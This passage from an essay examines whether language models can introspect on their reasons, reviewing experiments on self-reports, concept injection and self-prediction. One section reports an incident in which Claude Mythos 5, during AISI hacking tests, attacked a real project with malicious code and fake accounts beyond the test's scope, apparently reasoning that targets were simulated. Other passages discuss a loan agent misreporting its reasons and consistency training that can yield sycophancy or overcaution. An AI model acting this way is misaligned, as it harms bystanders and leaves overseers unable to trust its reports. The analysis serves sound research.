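| Who gave the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
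|---|---|---|
| The original model, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| The model trained on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same model after further training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The original models could only use common sense, which was almost no help because the preferences were random. The models trained on choices did much better, but at a correlation of 0.54, the weights they used account for only about 29% of the variation in the weights they reported (0.54² ≈ 0.29).

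The last row comes from a second experiment. The researchers showed the models the correct weights for half of the agents and tested them on the other half, then repeated this with the halves swapped. The models had never seen the tested agents' weights written down, so they had learned something general about reporting. Their reports were nearly as accurate as those of the people choosing homes in Morris and colleagues' study.

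A third experiment used 100 new agents, such as Jean Valjean choosing a breakfast cereal, for whom the models had learned no preferences. The models had to rely on what they already assumed about each character. Training on accurate reports still raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. But common sense may explain more of the accuracy here. A model that assumes Jean Valjean would want a cheap cereal can use that assumption both to choose and to report, and an outsider might well assume the same.

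Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the models' accurate reports came from introspection. Learning to make the choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports without introspecting.

People can learn in a similar way. Someone who buys wine for a fussy employer may learn both to pick good bottles and to say that the employer dislikes sweet wines. She doesn't need to watch herself choose to say so. The models were likewise choosing on Macbeth's behalf, and they may have reported a fact they had learned about Macbeth.

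The comparison with the original models shows that the information came from the training, but it also leaves out the most relevant observer, a statistician who could have calculated the weights from the same 5,000 choices. Because the models reported how they weigh things in general, the experiments do not show whether a model can say what decided a particular choice.

### What would show privileged access?

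According to Plunkett and colleagues, Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own responses to a prompt without actually responding. Each model predicted its own responses better than other models could.

Binder and colleagues recognised that a model could do this by simulating itself, though it looks like privileged access. If someone asks a model whether its answer to a question would begin with a vowel, the model could work out the answer internally and check its first letter. A diner can likewise predict what she would order by imagining the menu and choosing, without necessarily learning why she would choose it.

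Other evidence of self-knowledge depends on clues that anyone can read. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that correctly identified its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks its words. Song and colleagues (2025) found that such reports followed the style of what the model had just written. The model generally reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting was. A different model that saw the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature just as well.

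Song and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter standard, summarised in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026). A model counts as introspecting only if it is more reliable about itself than any process a third party could run with the same amount of computation or less. This is demanding because the third party may use a better method than the model does. The limit on computation helps the model, since an outsider with unlimited computing power could run a copy of it thousands of times and count the results.

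Whether the Macbeth experiments meet this standard depends on what the third party is allowed to see. Someone who sees only the question about condos can only guess, but someone who also has the training choices can fit the weights with little computation, and would probably estimate them more accurately than a model whose reports correlate with them at 0.54.

Lindsey (2025) avoided this problem by changing a model's internal activity without changing the text. In this technique, called concept injection, a researcher adds a pattern that represents a concept, such as bread, to the model's activity. The prompt explained that a researcher might inject "thoughts" on some trials and asked what the model detected. Some of Anthropic's Claude models noticed a fair share of the injections and rarely reported one that had not happened. Because nobody could have told the trials apart by reading the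 prompt, this is better evidence of privileged access than the other studies offer. However, a model could notice an injected thought without knowing that the thought influenced a choice.

Aoki and colleagues tested whether models can also control such internal states. They told a model to repeat one fixed sentence and gave it a score after each repetition. The score depended on the model's internal activity, for example on how strongly that activity represented the sentence as positive, but the model was not told this. Over 50 rounds, four models showed only small effects that varied from one setting to another. This counts against reliable control of internal states but is weaker evidence about reporting them, since people usually know that they are hungry even though they can't stop being hungry by trying.

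### Can the input explain the results?

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires both privileged access and what they call second-order computation, meaning that the model represents something about its own internal representations. They give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a network's activity passes some threshold. The rule may be very accurate, but nothing in it represents the network's states as states of the network.

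Some experiments test whether a model can predict facts about its own internal activity. Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short moral stories, such as one about a mother telling a crying baby she loved her. They labelled each story 0 or 1 based on a calculation from the model's own activity. After seeing some labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new stories better than chance.

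Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to do the same task using only the initial encoding of the words, before any processing by the model. The classifiers did at least as well as the model in the version of the experiment where they were tested. Singh and colleagues also created labels that still depended on the model's activity but were unrelated to the stories' meaning. On these, the model did little better than it would have by always giving the more common label. It had apparently been classifying the stories rather than reading its own activity.

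They found the same problem in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who gave models false evidence against things they knew, for instance evidence that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict which of three groups their own internal measure of belief would fall into. They were right 42–54% of the time. Classifiers that never saw the false evidence, only the encodings of two words such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50–57% of the time. These results show that the task did not require inside information, though they do not prove that the models lacked it.

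An input-only classifier cannot explain Lindsey's results, so Singh and colleagues added a different control. On some trials they injected nothing and instead added a line to the prompt, such as "You are obsessed with X." Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern when asked only whether there had been an injection, but they also reported injections on many of the trials where the prompt alone had pushed them towards a concept.

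The researchers then let the models choose whether to report an injection, a manipulated prompt or no intervention. Llama did about as well as chance, and mostly picked the injection. Qwen could not tell the two kinds of manipulation apart either, and strongly favored answering that nothing had happened. The models seem to have detected that something was unusual without detecting what it was. A model that reports an injection whenever something is unusual will often be right, but if it also does so when only the prompt was manipulated, it is not really monitoring its internal state.

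Singh and colleagues could not run this control on the Claude model that Lindsey used, so that model may do better. They also think researchers could probably train models to tell the two manipulations apart, but that even this would not establish second-order computation.

Singh and colleagues' critique is convincing about inner monitoring, but reporting a reason may not require any. An agent who avows a reason while acting need not inspect her mind to find it. They explicitly exempt accounts on which we know our minds by interpreting ourselves, as Carruthers thinks, or by considering the world. A model could therefore fail all of their tests and still report its reasons truly. But we would need to know that it reported those reasons *because* they were its reasons.

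### Predicting oneself without thinking aloud

In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion than Singh and colleagues. They tested 11 models without training them to predict themselves. For example, a model might have to name the third word of an answer it had not yet written, or identify which of several paraphrased questions had produced one of its answers. The models could not write any reasoning first, so they could not draft the answer and check it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it (*p* = 0.021).

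This advantage is consistent with privileged access but does not establish it. The other models had no chance to study the one they were predicting, so they were not equally informed. A model can also simulate itself internally without writing anything down. The overall scores are less clear than the headline result, since the reported average for self-prediction (64.2%) is lower than the averages for five of the individual models.

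The most interesting task involved 196 ethical dilemmas, selected because other AI models disagreed about them. Each model gave the probability that it would take each of two actions, under three conditions:

- It answered immediately.
- It reasoned step by step and then answered.
- It answered immediately, but with a prediction of what it would conclude if it reasoned step by step.

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the predictions were much closer to the model's conclusions after reasoning than the immediate answers were. Naphade and colleagues infer that the model has access to its long-term behaviour without carrying it out.

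Their own explanation suggests a different interpretation. They found that a smaller model, Qwen3-32B, spread its attention more evenly over the words of the dilemma when it was predicting itself. Copying this attention pattern into the run where the model answered immediately produced 23.9% of the difference between the two answers. They conjecture that wider attention leads to a more careful analysis of the dilemma, as reasoning would.

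If so, the model predicted its decision by thinking harder about the dilemma rather than by introspecting, much as Moran's deliberating agents answer questions about themselves by making up their minds. The answer can be correct and can come from a source that outsiders lack, but it is more a decision than a report. It also doesn't explain why the model will make that choice.

### When a choice and a report have the same source

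In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the connection between choice and report that the other studies do not establish. They distinguish a report's faithfulness, or accuracy, from its grounding. A report is grounded if it arises from the process it describes. They call a model that is accurate without being grounded a "correct confabulator". The woman who read her reason off a calendar may also have been a correct confabulator.

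They repeated the Macbeth experiment with openly available models, whose internal workings they could examine. They trained the models only on choices, never on reports. In the largest, Qwen3-32B, accurate reports appeared long after good choices:

| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's choices with the agents' preferences | 0.82 | 0.92 |
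| Correlation of its reports with its choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

So a model can act on preferences quite reliably and still be almost unable to report them. The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models never became able to report their preferences. Their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, and the researchers do not know why.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. To find out what changed between the two stages, the researchers removed parts of what the model had learned, one layer at a time. The later version depended on layers five or six places earlier than the first version did. Perhaps the preferences have to be available before the text reaches the layers that put them into words. An experiment with a 14-billion-parameter model supports this idea. That model reported its preferences badly when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers,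 but much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

They then built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made the same kind of choice well, but only one could report its preferences accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each newly trained component contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the similarity between the two patterns averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones. The researchers also switched on only the components that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer components than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

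This suggests that the accurate models' reports were right because they drew on some of the same stored preferences as the models' choices. Behavioural tests cannot provide this evidence. People can apply the method without understanding a report, so it might help with reports they have no way to check.

The method cannot yet settle individual cases, because the scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters overlap. Some of the accurate models with low scores may be correct confabulators. The setting is also very simple, with five attributes and additive preferences.

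The fact that a model's report and its choice have the same source also does not show that the model observed the choice. Falling air pressure causes both a barometer's reading and the coming storm, so the barometer is a good guide to the storm even though it does not detect rain. A model's report could be a good guide to its choices in the same way. That would make the report trustworthy, but it would not show that the model treated any attribute of a condo as a reason to choose it.

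### A model that called an act harmful and did it anyway

These experiments concern choices that researchers designed, but *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), examines a choice that nobody had planned. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model attacked a real software project unrelated to the test. It submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. Nobody was harmed. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions beyond the intended scope of the test, affecting real people or organisations, in 9 of 43 runs. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

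AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation, using a method described in The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The researchers gave the model a summary of what it had done so far, then either let it continue or asked whether going ahead with the attack would be harmful. In some versions they edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected with the test, but this did not lower the rate at which the model attacked. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

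One could call the harm an idle premise, a consideration that the model accepted but that did not affect its actions. If a target is a real bystander, that is a strong reason not to attack it, so an agent that reasoned from this fact should have attacked less often after reading the edited summary.

But the model gave its answers and carried out its attacks in separate runs. Suppose a man knows that his wife is allergic to walnuts and would say so if asked, but buys a walnut cake without thinking about it. Her allergy never entered his reasoning, so it is not an idle premise of his decision. If he had thought of it in the shop and bought the cake anyway, it would have been idle or outweighed. The Indian Express reports that Mythos 5 justified its attacks by concluding that the targets were simulated, without considering whether it might do harm. In those runs, the judgement that the attack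 was harmful seems to have been missing from the model's reasoning rather than idle, although the model was capable of making it.

The model concluded that the targets were simulated, but that may not be why it attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues found that its arguments for this conclusion were often invalid. According to The Indian Express, it never made the opposite mistake of concluding that a simulated target was real. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. The model may have reasoned towards a conclusion that would let it continue its task, much as the model with the trigonometry hint worked backwards from an answer of 4.

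If the model was willing to attack only because it believed the target was simulated, evidence that the target was real should have affected whether it attacked. But the model could have dismissed this evidence as part of the simulation, leaving its belief unchanged. This is less likely because, when asked directly, it often accepted that real people would suffer. Still, being asked may have led the model to take the evidence more seriously than it did while attacking.

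That an attack would hurt someone is a reason to stop only for an agent that aims to avoid hurting people, or at least gives this some weight. Mythos 5 could answer the theoretical question about harm correctly whatever its practical aims were. Von Wright's man who concludes "I must do that" and then does nothing has reasoned in a similar way. The model's answers were therefore good evidence of what it could recognise as harmful, but poor evidence of what it would refrain from doing.

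When Anthropic replayed the original incident from a particular point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in between 0% and 13% (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). But Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies.

### Changing the report or changing the conduct

If a model's descriptions of itself do not match its behaviour, developers could train it until they do. Pres and colleagues propose doing this as part of a general method for making models consistent. In one version, training looks for the settings θ of the model that maximise

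*L*(θ) + λ E[φ]

Here *L* measures how well the model does its ordinary work. The score φ is 0 when a description fits the behaviour it describes and −1 when it does not, and E[φ] is the average score over many outputs. λ is the weight given to a mismatch relative to ordinary performance.

When a model's description of itself doesn't match its behavior, the formula does not determine which should change. Pres and colleagues distinguish self-description training, which changes what a model says about itself, from self-alignment training, which changes what it does. Developers could train Mythos 5 to predict its attacks truthfully or to stop attacking. Truthful predictions would at least warn the people running the test.

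A consistency score might miss a model that calls an attack harmful and then carries it out, because the two are contradictory only if we treat calling it harmful as a commitment not to attack. To catch this, the developers would have to build that commitment into φ, or ask the model whether it would attack instead of whether attacking was harmful.

The invented loan agent shows how differently a mismatch can disappear. It said that it went by income, but 28 of its 100 decisions changed when testers swapped the postcode. Training could remove the mismatch in several ways:

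| What training changes | What the agent does afterwards | Does it now go by income, as it said? |
|---|---|---|
| The report | It admits that postcode affects its decisions. | No, but its report is more accurate. |
| The report | It says only that it considers each application as a whole. | No. Its claim is too vague to be wrong. |
| The conduct | It passes every application to a human. | No. It no longer decides anything. |
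| The conduct | It ignores postcodes and decides by income. | Yes, if it takes income to support the decision. |

Pres and colleagues acknowledge empty solutions like the middle two, such as models that avoid contradicting themselves by becoming too cautious to be useful. To prevent this, they suggest also rewarding helpful and specific answers, or limiting how far training can move the model from its starting point. They also cite evidence that consistency training can make some models more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. They aim to correct particular inconsistencies rather than make models perfectly consistent.

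Correcting the report, as in the first row, is valuable because it lets an applicant or a regulator see the problem, even though it doesn't change the agent's conduct. But the agent might learn to mention postcodes in the right cases without drawing on whatever makes postcodes affect its decisions. It would then be a correct confabulator, and its reports might be wrong when it met an unfamiliar kind of application. Atkinson and colleagues' comparison of choosing and reporting might help to detect this.

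Correcting the conduct is like putting butter in the basket because it is on the shopping list. It is the only change in the table that can make the agent act on its stated reason, though it may not. Training might produce an agent that reacts automatically to a low figure, so testers would still need to check whether it reconsiders when a wealthy guarantor makes the figure irrelevant. If it does, there is good reason to think it refuses people because they may be unable to repay.

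The better correction depends on whether the stated reason is a good one. Income is a better basis for a loan decision than postcode, so here the agent's conduct should change. But if the agent made sound decisions based on missed payments and wrongly said they were based on income, training it to decide by income would be a mistake.

Neither kind of training changes the reasons for earlier decisions, just as Peter's reason for enlisting would not change if he later became a patriot. If the agent refused someone last month because of her postcode, the explanation it gave her is still false, even if it now decides every application by income.
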